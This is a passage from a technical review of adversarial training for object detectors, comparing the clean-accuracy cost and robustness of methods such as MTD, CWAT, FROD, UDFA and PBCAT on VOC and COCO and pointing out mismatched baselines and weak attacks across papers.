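Most of these papers use the same budget for training and testing, but Lébé and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1 during training and 5 during testing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Training an SSD with MTD on VOC lowered clean AP50 from 78.7 to 64.1, a drop of 14.6 points or 19%, and raised AP50 under A_cls from 0.8 to 16.8.

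The detector of Lébé and colleagues lost less clean accuracy than Zhang and Wang's MTD detector, which lost 24.1 points. This doesn't show that Lébé and colleagues' version of MTD is more efficient, because their detector clearly trained on much weaker perturbations. Its training budget was 1, while changing every value of a 300-by-300 image by 8 levels out of 255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 16.

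Budgets are even harder to compare when a defence also covers patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train detectors on COCO with a patch on each object and a faint perturbation over the whole image. The faint perturbation has a budget of 4, but the patch may change pixels far more, so the patch's area is also part of the training budget. Doubling the patch's size made the detector markedly less robust. They suggest that a large patch may destroy so much of an object that too little is left to learn from. *PBCAT* also starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone, so its loss of clean accuracy would not be comparable with those above.

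### Matching the standard detector

A measurement of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training should compare two detectors that differ only in whether they were adversarially trained. Lébé and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their detector with limits on how strongly most layers amplify a perturbation scored 65.1 on clean images after standard training and 61.2 after MTD, so adversarial training lowered its score by 3.9 points. The final score was 17.5 points below the ordinary SSD's 78.7, a gap that reflects the whole defence, including the limited layers. A reader who saw only the 3.9-point loss could conclude that this detector had kept nearly all its accuracy, when most of the loss had come before adversarial training began.

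Smaller design differences can distort the comparison too. Lébé and colleagues also trained an MTD detector with batch normalisation layers, which Zhang and Wang had used in their SSD. These layers rescale features using statistics from the current batch of images. This MTD detector scored 46.6 on clean images, 32.1 points below the ordinary SSD. But the ordinary SSD has no batch normalisation, so the 32.1-point gap combines the effects of batch normalisation and MTD. Separating them would require a standard SSD with batch normalisation.

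The same problem affects five of the six robust COCO detectors that Zhang and Wang trained, because they report a standard detector's score only for SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. That detector scored 39.8 on clean images, while their SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 18.0 after MTD. Some of the 21.8-point gap may come from the backbone, but readers can't tell how much without the score of a standard ResNet-50 detector. For VOC, they tested MTD with several other backbones and detector designs but reported only the scores under attack, so readers can't calculate the loss in clean accuracy for those detectors.

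Training time can also differ. Li and colleagues trained their SSD adversarially for 240 epochs (passes through the training set) after its standard training. A standard SSD given the same extra training time on clean images would be a closer match. Its clean score might be higher or lower than 76.2, and the measured loss of clean accuracy would change by the same amount.

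## What reduces the clean cost, and does robustness survive?

The best-supported way to reduce the drop in clean accuracy is to start from a backbone already adversarially trained on image classification. On VOC, this helped cut the drop for a Faster R-CNN from 21.9 to 10.7 points, while robust mAP rose from 19.0 to 32.2. For several other methods, the reported drop is only a few points, or there is even a gain. Most of these methods use much smaller perturbations in training, and the evidence for their robustness comes from weak attacks or from tests without an attacker.

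### Adversarially pre-trained backbones

The robust detectors in the previous section used backbones with ordinary pre-training or none at all. Li and colleagues saw two problems with ordinary pre-training. The backbone itself is easy to fool, and adversarial training needs a lot of data, while detection datasets are small. They therefore moved part of the adversarial training to ImageNet. Their recipe has four parts:

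- The backbone starts with weights from adversarial training on ImageNet.
- During fine-tuning, the backbone's learning rate is one tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector, which helps to preserve its robustness.
- The optimiser is AdamW.
- Fine-tuning uses "free" adversarial training, in which each gradient calculation updates both the perturbation and the detector's weights.

The detector's design stays the same. The table compares the recipe with adversarial training from an ordinary backbone. In both cases the training attack maximises the summed loss, and the test attack is A_cls with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. VOC scores are AP50 at a budget of 8, and COCO scores are COCO AP at a budget of 4.

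| Data and detector | Clean, standard | Clean, ordinary backbone | Clean, recipe | A_cls, ordinary backbone | A_cls, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, SSD | 76.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 80.4 | 58.5 | 69.7 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| COCO, FCOS | 41.9 | 22.6 | 30.5 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| COCO, DN-DETR | 41.4 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 11.0 | 16.8 |

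Both scores improved for every detector. On COCO, the clean cost fell from 13.0–19.3 points to 9.6–11.4. CWA was stronger than A_cls against three of the new detectors, but never by more than a point.

The recipe helped SSD much less than Faster R-CNN, and SSD still lost 18.0 points of clean AP50. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, since their SSD takes 300 by 300 pixel images and their Faster R-CNN takes 1000 by 600 pixel images.

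The recipe also makes adversarial training worthwhile when fewer images are attacked. By the break-even formula in the previous section, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on VOC now has a higher average score than the standard one once an attacker alters about 25% of the images, down from 54%. For the three COCO detectors, the break-even share falls from 54–65% to 37–43%.

Adversarial pre-training takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training because it runs two or three attack steps before each update. But researchers have published many adversarially pre-trained backbones, so a team building a detector can usually download one.

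### How fine-tuning can erase a robust backbone

The backbone accounts for only part of the improvement. Li and colleagues changed each part of the recipe separately for the Faster R-CNN on VOC. "SGD" is stochastic gradient descent. The ordinary backbones come from a standard detector already trained on VOC.

| Backbone pre-training | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
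| Ordinary | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, switching to the robust backbone adds 6.2 points on clean images and 10.0 under attack. The lower learning rate and AdamW together add another 5.0 points on clean images and 3.2 under attack.

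With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone is hardly better than an ordinary one, apparently because large updates erase most of what it learned on ImageNet. Freezing the backbone avoids this but prevents it from adapting to the detection data. A tenth of the full rate was the best compromise, and doubling that lowered the scores to 63.4 and 28.5, so it is worth rechecking the learning rate when applying the recipe to a new detector.

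Longer training does not replace a robust backbone. Detectors with ordinary backbones improved slightly when Li and colleagues trained them up to ten times longer, then levelled off well below the recipe's scores. Doubling the recipe's own training time raised clean AP50 from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowered A_cls from 32.2 to 31.2.

Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because a perturbation grows as it passes through a network, so it is easiest to contain in the early layers. They tested this on an image classifier by splitting a ResNet-50 into two halves with about the same number of weights. Adversarial training of the early half alone gave 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.6% under PGD-20 at a budget of 4. Training only the later half gave 76.2% and 9.9%. The later half couldn't make up for features that the attack had already damaged.

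### The number of replays

Free adversarial training, which the fast version of CWAT also uses, works through each batch of images $m$ times in a row. After each update of the weights, the program changes the perturbation for the next pass:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_d),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

The last perturbation from each batch carries over to the next, so on the first pass each image has a perturbation made for a different image. This happens in half the passes when $m$ is 2, a quarter when it is 4 and a sixth when it is 6. A higher $m$ therefore means that a larger share of passes use perturbations made for the images they are applied to.

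More replays also mean fewer separate visits to each image, because the total number of passes stays the same. In a 24-epoch schedule, training visits each image 12 times with two replays, six times with four and four times with six. Both effects could lower clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested all three settings with their Faster R-CNN on VOC and compared them with full adversarial training, which runs ten PGD steps before every weight update. The last column gives the share of attacked images at which each detector performs as well as the standard one, based on its A_cls score.

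| Training | Clean AP50 | Clean cost | A_cls | A_loc | CWA | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 replays | 75.7 | 4.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 | 16% |
| Free, 4 replays | 69.7 | 10.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 | 25% |
| Free, 6 replays | 64.7 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 | 34% |
| Full, 10 PGD steps | 68.9 | 11.5 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 | 26% |

With two replays, the detector loses only 4.7 points of clean accuracy and does better under all three attacks than any of the team's detectors with ordinary backbones. Going from two replays to four lowers clean accuracy by another 6.0 points and raises accuracy under A_cls by 6.5. Four replays are therefore the better choice only if an attacker alters roughly half or more of the images, or if failures under attack are especially harmful. With six replays, the detector does worse on every measure than with four.

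Li and colleagues use four replays by default because that setting does best under attack. Their headline loss of 10.7 points in clean accuracy comes from this setting. Choosing the number of replays to favor clean images could have cut that loss by more than half with the same recipe. Full adversarial training gives almost the same scores as four replays but takes about ten times as long.

### Stronger backbones

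A more robust backbone improves the detector further. Li and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, each from a different adversarial pre-training procedure. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classifies 36.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the two ConvNeXt-T versions classify 44.4% and 48.8% correctly. The table gives COCO AP on clean images and then under A_cls at a budget of 4.

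| Detector | ResNet-50 (36.4%) | ConvNeXt-T (44.4%) | ConvNeXt-T (48.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 29.9 / 14.8 | 32.6 / 17.5 | 34.3 / 19.0 |
| FCOS | 30.5 / 15.5 | 33.8 / 18.5 | 35.6 / 19.8 |
| DN-DETR | 31.8 / 16.8 | 33.9 / 17.9 | 34.2 / 19.9 |

The two ConvNeXt-T columns are the most informative because they differ only in pre-training. Better pre-training raised both the clean and attacked scores of all three detectors, so there was no trade-off between the two scores at this stage.

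The team then made the backbone deeper and the rest of the detector smaller. The resulting version of FCOS scored 36.6 on clean images and 21.0 under A_cls, both the team's best results on COCO. It also ran slightly faster than the original.

Its clean cost is unknown because Li and colleagues don't report a standard detector with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Its score of 36.6 is 5.3 points below the 41.9 of their standard FCOS, but that detector has a ResNet-50 backbone. A standard FCOS with ConvNeXt-T would probably score higher, so the clean cost is probably larger than 5.3 points.

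### Robust backbones without adversarial fine-tuning

Despite the backbone's importance, swapping in a robust one was not enough to make a detector robust in *FROD* (Awais, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and trained it on clean VOC images. The backbone lost its robustness, and the detector scored 0.6 mAP under PGD-10 on the classification loss with a budget of 8.

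They then made two changes. First, they retrained at most one of the backbone's four blocks of layers, because each extra block they retrained made the detector more accurate on clean images but less robust. Second, FROD updates the batch normalisation layers' averages on the detection data, whereas detection software usually keeps the averages from ImageNet.

A second version, FROD-DAT, adds some adversarial training. It trains on clean images for 30 epochs, then on images perturbed by one-step attacks for the remaining 20. An extra loss keeps the backbone's features close to those of a frozen copy of the original robust backbone.

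| RetinaNet on VOC | Clean AP50 | A_cls, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| Robust backbone, no other change | 59.6 | 0.6 |
| FROD, but with ImageNet averages | 64.1 | 10.2 |
| FROD | 67.1 | 20.2 |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 25.2 |

FROD reaches 20.2 without training on any attacked detection images. Updating the averages accounts for about half of that and also improves clean accuracy.

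The table's comparison on clean images, a 2.3-point gain for FROD and no loss for FROD-DAT, is too generous because the detector with the ordinary backbone did not update its averages. Updating them added 3.0 points to FROD and might have helped the ordinary detector too.

The paper's main comparison uses a different baseline, a standard detector with a clean score of 75.2. The caption describes the detectors as RetinaNets, but the standard detector's row exactly matches the SSD results in the CWAT paper, so it probably comes from there. Subtracting FROD's score from 75.2 would mix the effect of the defence with the difference between two detectors.

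Awais and colleagues also tried Faster R-CNN. FROD-DAT scored 66.9 on clean images and 25.0 under attack, while Li and colleagues' recipe scored 69.7 and 32.2 with the same type of detector and backbone, even though its test attack ran for twice as many steps. Adversarial fine-tuning throughout therefore seems worthwhile, although other training settings differ between the two papers.

### Clean training images and feature alignment

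Another approach is to mix clean images into the adversarial training. Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, gave the clean and attacked versions of each image equal weight. They also cut the perturbation budget for training to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale (about 2.6 out of 255). In early tests with one-step training attacks, a smaller budget improved the scores on both clean and attacked images. They suspected that larger steps caused catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes robust to one-step attacks but few others.

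To this they added feature alignment, which pushes the backbone to produce similar features for clean and attacked images. The reasoning starts from a bound on how much a perturbation $\delta$ can change the features $f$:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le\Big(\prod_{k}L_k\Big)\|\delta\|$$

Here $L_k$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. Ten layers that each magnify it by a factor of up to 1.5 could together magnify it by a factor of about 58. If the backbone keeps the two sets of features close, the later layers have a smaller difference to magnify.

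The training loss has two alignment terms. One compares the features of the attacked image with those of the clean image in the same detector. The other compares them with the clean-image features of a "teacher", a standard detector trained beforehand. Both terms first average the features over the whole image.

Xu and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on COCO at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7 out of 255. The attacked score is the mean score under PGD attacks with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

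| Training | Clean AP50 | Clean cost | Mean attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 | – | 6.5 |
| Plain adversarial, half clean images | 49.0 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| MTD, half clean images | 48.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| With feature alignment | 51.0 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

Plain adversarial training reduces clean accuracy only slightly, and feature alignment recovers two points. The gain in robustness is also small. Plain adversarial training adds 2.4 points under attack, and feature alignment brings the total gain to 5.5.

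The attack is also weak. The step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so ten steps can reach the limit only if a pixel value moves in the same direction at every step. The average also includes a one-step attack. A standard YOLOv3 still had an AP50 of 6.5 under these attacks, while Li and colleagues' standard detectors had between 0.1 and 1.4 under A_cls at about half the budget.

Xu and colleagues don't report a standard detector on VOC, so the clean cost is unknown, but they do show that feature alignment helps more when the training attack is stronger. When the attack went from one step to three, YOLOv3's clean score fell from 72.4 to 60.4 with plain adversarial training, and its mean attacked score stayed at 20.1. With alignment, the clean score fell only from 74.5 to 67.7, and the mean attacked score rose from 21.7 to 24.1. Alignment therefore added 2.1 points of clean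 accuracy with one-step training and 7.3 with three-step training.

LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues' detector with limited layers, applies the same bound more directly. Its protection does not depend on which attacks appear in training, but the limits make it harder to separate similar objects. After both were trained with MTD, LipSSD scored 2.9 points lower than an ordinary SSD on clean VOC images, and its lowest score under attack was 1.9 points lower.

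### Adversarial images as data augmentation

Some work uses adversarial training mainly to improve clean accuracy. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses attacked images as extra training data for EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, in sizes from the small D0 to the large D5.

Their method, Det-AdvProp, adapts an idea from image classification. Clean and attacked images produce features with different averages, so a batch normalisation layer that processes both computes statistics that suit neither. Det-AdvProp therefore uses a main set of these layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones, with all other weights shared. As in MTD, it attacks the two losses separately and trains on the more damaging of the two resulting images. After training, it discards the auxiliary set.

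The training budget is only 1. The table gives COCO AP on ordinary COCO images and on COCO-C, which adds 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as snow, blur and camera noise, to the test images at five levels of severity.

| Training | D1, clean | D1, corrupted | D3, clean | D3, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Standard, three times as long | 40.3 | 24.4 | 47.0 | 28.8 |
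| MTD | 38.0 | 24.7 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 30.8 |

Even at this tiny budget, MTD lowered clean AP by 2.2 points for D1 and 1.5 for D3, while Det-AdvProp raised it by 0.3 and 0.8. Det-AdvProp training takes about three times as long as standard training, so the second row is the fairest baseline. Against it, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 0.6.

The gains for the smaller detectors also depend on choosing the type of attack after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues tried untargeted attacks, which raise the loss, and milder targeted ones, which push the detector towards random labels. For each detector, they report the version with the better clean score. Untargeted attacks, the usual kind in adversarial training, lowered the clean AP of D0, D1 and D2 by 0.1 to 0.3 points but raised that of D3, D4 and D5 by at least 0.5 points. Larger detectors may have enough capacity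 to learn from the harder images without losing accuracy on clean ones.

The robustness in this paper is robustness to natural corruption and to a change of dataset. Neither involves an attacker who searches for the worst change to each image, so a higher score on snowy or blurred pictures does not imply a higher score under PGD. (D3 gained 2.0 points on COCO-C.)

Chen and colleagues also found that better pre-training hardly helped, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Chen's team fine-tuned EfficientDets from backbones that did better on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet images, including one pre-trained on adversarial examples, and the advantage disappeared. But they fine-tuned on clean images for up to 300 epochs, which could have erased the benefits of pre-training. The failed backbone swap in *FROD* is consistent with this explanation, so a robust backbone probably helps only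 if fine-tuning preserves its robustness.

### Self-distillation

Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021) tested Det-AdvProp under attack in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* and proposed their own method, UDFA, which builds on the feature alignment in Xu's 2020 paper. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a teacher. UDFA uses self-distillation, in which the teacher is the standard version of the same detector and the student starts as a copy of it.

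The earlier method pulls the student's features for an attacked image towards two targets, the teacher's clean features and the student's own clean features. These targets can diverge because the student's clean features drift during training. UDFA adds a third term that keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's. It also compares features inside and outside the objects separately instead of averaging them over the whole image.

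Half of the training loss again comes from clean images, and the training attack takes a single step of size 2. The table gives COCO-style AP on VOC for GFLv2, a one-stage detector, with a ResNet-34 backbone. The test attack has a budget of 8 and maximises the summed loss.

| Training | Clean AP | PGD-1 | PGD-2 | PGD-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.9 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Standard, then more clean training | 53.9 | 16.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
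| Plain adversarial | 53.1 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| MTD | 53.4 | 23.2 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Feature alignment | 53.6 | 23.3 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Det-AdvProp | 55.8 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| UDFA | 56.1 | 22.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 |

Det-AdvProp has the second-highest clean score, but its robustness nearly vanishes by the fourth attack step. Under PGD-4, it does no better than a standard detector with some extra clean training. One likely reason is that the detector in use lacks the normalisation layers that handled attacked images during training.

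Adding Det-AdvProp's separate layers to UDFA had a similar effect. With the same detector, clean AP rose from 56.1 to 57.3, and the mean score over the three attacks fell from 14.8 to 10.6.

UDFA scores 1.2 points higher than the standard detector on clean images and has the highest score under PGD-2 and PGD-4. The clean gain rises to 2.2 points when the baseline is a standard detector with extra training on clean images, because that training lowered the detector's AP by 1.0 point, probably through overfitting.

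But four steps are too few to establish robustness. UDFA's score fell from 22.6 with one step to 12.4 with two and 9.4 with four, so it was still falling at the highest step count tested. The mean of 14.8, which the paper uses in its main comparison, is high largely because it includes the one-step attack. Under PGD-4, UDFA's AP50 is 28.2 but its AP75 is only 3.7, so most of the remaining boxes fit poorly.

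Xu and colleagues ran longer tests on COCO with detectors trained on a subset of 25,000 images. With a ResNet-50 backbone, UDFA scored 34.4 AP on clean images and 10.0 at the highest of eight attack strengths, while the standard detector scored 31.2 and 7.2. UDFA's lead was 3.2 points on clean images and 2.8 under attack. Its score was lowest at the fourth attack strength, at 9.5, and then rose slightly. A well-tuned attack should not become less effective at higher strengths, and it should not leave a standard detector with 7.2 AP.

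UDFA may improve clean accuracy and add some robustness, but the evidence is thin. RobustDet also seemed robust at almost no loss of clean accuracy until Li and colleagues tested it with smaller attack steps. Unlike RobustDet, UDFA doesn't switch between two sets of weights, so it may not fail in the same way. Testing it with 20 attack steps of size 2 on the classification loss alone would show how robust it is.

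### Patches and printed clothing

The remedies so far address faint changes to the whole image, but an attacker in the street is more likely to use a printed patch or patterned clothing. *PBCAT*, by Li and colleagues, trains detectors on patches and faint changes together, and some of its design choices should help limit the loss of clean accuracy.

PBCAT places a square patch at a random point near the centre of each object's box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to infer the box from the patch. PBCAT then divides the patch into a grid, computes the loss gradient for each cell, and keeps only the half of the cells with the largest gradients, so more of the object stays visible. It also needs the faint perturbation, because training on patches alone protected poorly against patterned clothing, which covers a much larger area.

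PBCAT uses free adversarial training, so it takes about as long as standard training. In person-detection tests, a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT scored 60.2 AP against AdvTexture, an attack that covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and 56.4 AP against AdvCaT, which disguises the pattern as camouflage. The best earlier defence scored 29.7 points lower against AdvTexture.

These scores aren't comparable to the A_cls results, because the clothing attacks aren't limited to small changes in each pixel and the test covers only one class. They also don't measure the clean cost, which would be the difference in AP between a standard Faster R-CNN and a PBCAT-trained one, both tested on the same images of people in ordinary clothes.

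## Why do papers give different numbers for the same method?

Three papers report robust mAP of 29.1, 22.1 and 19.6 for an MTD-trained SSD on Pascal VOC under A_cls, all at a budget of 8. The test attacks differ, and so do the detectors, because each team trained its own with a slightly different recipe. Other gaps between papers come from largely different attacks that have the same name, and from tables that combine scores from several sources.

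### MTD in three papers

Zhang and Wang introduced MTD in 2019. Chen et al. and Li et al. later trained their own versions for comparison. The middle column gives results for the fast version of MTD, the only one Chen et al. report for VOC.

| SSD on VOC | Zhang and Wang | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pre-trained SSD | SSD trained on clean VOC images |
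| Test attack | Probably PGD-20 | PGD-10 | PGD-20, step size 2 |
| Standard SSD, clean | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| MTD, clean | 48.0 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Clean cost | 24.1 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| MTD, A_cls | 29.1 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| MTD, A_loc | 31.9 | 35.1 | 38.1 |

Zhang and Wang don't give the number of attack steps for these scores, but they use 20 elsewhere in the paper. They probably didn't use a one-step attack here, because their A_cls attack reduced the standard SSD to 1.5, while FGSM, which takes one step, reduced Chen and colleagues' standard SSD only to 16.2.

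Stronger attacks seem to explain why the A_cls scores fall from one paper to the next, since Li and colleagues used more steps than Chen and colleagues and tuned the step size. They don't explain why the A_loc scores rise, because a stronger attack would lower those too. Li and colleagues' detector has a higher clean score, which accounts for most of its higher A_loc score. But Chen and colleagues' detector scores higher than the original under A_loc despite scoring lower on clean images, so its clean score can't explain the increase.

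A_loc reduced the 2019 standard detector to 0.0 mAP but left the two later ones with 4.3 and 5.3. Either the 2019 version of the attack was more damaging or the 2019 detectors were easier to attack in this way. The papers don't give enough detail to tell which.

The training methods differ too. Chen and colleagues had no official code. They say the 2019 paper didn't give the number of steps in the training attack, so they chose the setting whose results came closest to the published ones. That match is weak evidence that they used the original settings, since several settings could produce similar scores.

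Zhang and Wang's pseudocode for MTD uses one step for each loss, but Chen and colleagues describe MTD as a ten-step method that needs 23 backward passes for every weight update: ten for each of the two losses, two to compare the resulting images and one to update the weights. With one step per loss, the total would be five. Chen and colleagues report that their fast CWAT trains 3.19 times as fast as MTD, but that advantage would presumably be smaller against a one-step MTD.

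Li and colleagues write down a different attack under the same name. In the original, MTD attacks each loss separately and keeps whichever whole image has the larger total loss. Their formula chooses between the losses for each object:

$$L_{MTD}=\sum_{i}\max\big(l_{cls,i},\,l_{loc,i}\big)$$

Here $l_{cls,i}$ and $l_{loc,i}$ are the classification and box-regression losses of object $i$. If an image shows a dog with a larger classification loss and a bus with a larger box-regression loss, an attack using this formula targets the dog's label and the bus's position together, while the original method targets a single loss with each perturbation. The formula also compares two losses that have different scales, so it may select the same one for nearly every object. If the team's code follows the formula, its MTD scores are for a variant of the method.

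Training length may also explain why the numbers differ. Li and colleagues trained their SSD for 240 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 192 and 224. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 16 and 20, which suggests a much shorter run. Both teams started from an SSD already trained to detect objects, so the starting weights are less likely to explain the 8.7-point gap between their clean scores. Zhang and Wang started from scratch and last cut the learning rate after 80,000 updates of 32 images each, or about 155 epochs.

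### When the ranking changes as well

Comparing methods within one paper avoids many of these problems, but the result may not hold in another paper. In 2019, MTD beat plain adversarial training on all three measures, but the two scored almost the same in tests by Li and colleagues.

| MTD's lead over plain adversarial training | Clean | A_cls | A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | +9.3 | +10.8 | +4.7 |
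| Li and colleagues | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Much of the change comes from the plain detector, whose clean score was 38.7 in the first paper and 54.8 in the second. MTD may be most useful when training starts from random weights, or the 2019 baseline may have been poor. No one appears to have trained both methods from both starting points, which would distinguish between these explanations.

A later replication reversed a second result from 2019. Zhang and Wang trained one SSD on attacks against the classification loss and another on attacks against the box-regression loss. Under A_cls, the attack on the classification loss, the first scored 21.8 and the second 23.7, which is surprising because only the first had trained on that kind of attack. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison, the first scored 23.6 and the second 14.6.

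The clean scores in the repeat, 46.7 and 51.9, are the same as in 2019, but every score under attack is different. Chen and colleagues say that they re-implemented these detectors and also present the original results, so the two rows probably combine copied clean scores with new scores under attack. If so, subtracting these clean scores from the new standard SSD's 75.2 would give a clean-accuracy cost for a pair of detectors that no one trained together.

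### MTD's clean cost on COCO

On COCO, MTD loses 12.0 points of clean accuracy in the original paper, 20.9 in Chen and colleagues' fast version, and 26.1 in their version without the speed-up.

| SSD on COCO, clean AP50 | Standard | MTD | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 39.8 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, fast version | 45.1 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, without the speed-up | 45.1 | 19.0 | 26.1 |

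The reported drop in clean accuracy differs by 8.9 points between the first two rows. The later MTD detector scored 3.6 points lower than the original, and the later standard detector scored 5.3 points higher, so more than half of the difference comes from a better baseline. Training the standard detector badly makes the drop look smaller, and Zhang and Wang's choice to train everything from scratch may have had that effect.

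### DAG on an undefended detector

An attack that barely harms an undefended detector can't show that a defended one is robust. The results for DAG, which pushes each object towards a randomly assigned wrong class, illustrate this. It was run in three papers on a standard SSD with a VGG-16 backbone.

| Paper | Clean mAP | mAP under DAG | What the paper says about its DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 72.1 | 0.3 | Budget of 8, steps follow the gradient's sign |
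| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 75.2 | 29.1 | Own version for one-stage detectors |
| Dong and colleagues (2022) | 77.5 | 4.9 | 150 steps |

The contrast is more extreme with a ResNet-50 backbone. Under DAG, Zhang and Wang's standard SSD fell to 0.4 mAP, while the standard SSD of Chen and colleagues apparently fell only from 80.6 to 79.5. Such a small drop in an undefended detector means the attack was very weak.

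Chen and colleagues don't report DAG's step count or step size, so the cause is uncertain. Too few steps would be enough to explain it. Dong and colleagues say they ran 150 steps to make the attack effective, and Lébé and colleagues used 100, compared with 40 for PGD. DAG's early stopping rule could also matter.

Chen and colleagues support their version by noting that their results resemble those in the paper that introduced UEA, another attack. But they also say that the UEA paper criticised attacks like DAG for transferring poorly, so the resemblance isn't very reassuring.

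Another sign of a weak attack is a detector that does better under it than on clean images. Chen and colleagues trained one SSD with a cap of 8 on each loss in the training attack. It scored 34.3 on clean images, but 45.7 under DAG and 38.9 under FGSM on the box-regression loss. Either the 34.3 is a misprint or this detector had come to rely on perturbed inputs. The experiment's largest drop in clean accuracy, 40.9 points, depends on this one number, so it is best to set that drop aside.

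Testing the DAG attack on an undefended detector first would have shown that it was weak. In the same VOC table, A_cls with ten steps reduced the standard SSD to 1.2 mAP and CWA reduced it to 0.6, so those two columns are much more informative than the DAG column. An attack that passes this check can still be too weak to test a defended detector. The A_cls attack of Dong and colleagues reduced a standard SSD to 1.8 mAP but did not reveal the weakness in RobustDet that smaller steps later exposed.

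### Borrowed baselines in RobustDet's tables

Dong and colleagues compare RobustDet with earlier defences in one table for VOC and one for COCO. They trained and attacked their own standard SSD, but the scores for the earlier defences match those in the two previous papers to the last digit. All 26 numbers have an exact counterpart:

- On VOC, the two detectors that trained on attacks against a single loss have the scores that Zhang and Wang published.
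- MTD's VOC scores also come from Zhang and Wang, except for the 18.2 under CWA. That one equals the score of the fast MTD detector of Chen and colleagues.
- CWAT's VOC scores are those of Chen and colleagues.
- On COCO, both the MTD and the CWAT scores match Chen and colleagues, although the MTD row cites Zhang and Wang.

Dong and colleagues explain in a footnote that a dash marks a result missing from existing work, which fits this reading. Reusing published scores is common practice and saves a lot of computing time. The problem is that they subtract those scores from their own SSD's score.

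| Data and detector | Clean mAP | Cost against its own standard SSD | Cost in RobustDet's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, MTD | 48.0 | 24.1 (from 72.1) | 29.5 (from 77.5) |
| VOC, CWAT | 51.3 | 23.9 (from 75.2) | 26.2 (from 77.5) |
| COCO, MTD (fast) | 24.2 | 20.9 (from 45.1) | 17.8 (from 42.0) |
| COCO, CWAT | 23.7 | 21.4 (from 45.1) | 18.3 (from 42.0) |

On VOC, the borrowed baseline makes both earlier defences appear to lose more clean accuracy than they did. On COCO, it makes them appear to lose less, because the new standard SSD was weaker than the one in the 2021 paper. The error therefore doesn't consistently favour RobustDet. But Dong and colleagues cite the VOC fall from 77.5 to 48.0, "nearly 30%", as evidence of the problem that RobustDet should solve, and about a fifth of that drop comes from comparing two unrelated SSDs.

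The robustness gains have the same flaw. In the VOC table, CWAT's gain over a standard detector under DAG is 45.4 points. Chen and colleagues ran the attack on their own CWAT and standard detectors and measured 50.3 and 29.1, a gain of 21.2 points.

The problem is subtler in the MTD row on VOC, which combines scores from two detectors trained by different teams. One scored 29.1 under A_cls, and the other scored 18.2 under CWA, the class-wise attack. The 10.9-point gap overstates the effect of switching attacks, because the second detector scored 22.1 under A_cls, 3.9 points above its CWA score.

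Scores in the same column can also come from attacks of different strength. Under DAG, the table lists 28.5 for MTD and 50.3 for CWAT, but the MTD score comes from an attack that left a standard SSD with 0.3 mAP, and the CWAT score from a weaker one that left a standard SSD with 29.1. Chen and colleagues also tested their fast MTD against the weaker attack, and it scored 48.6, only 1.7 points below CWAT.

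These combined tables still influence later work. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit relied on them in 2026 when they ranked RobustDet above both earlier defences.

### Differences that shift scores and differences that reverse rankings

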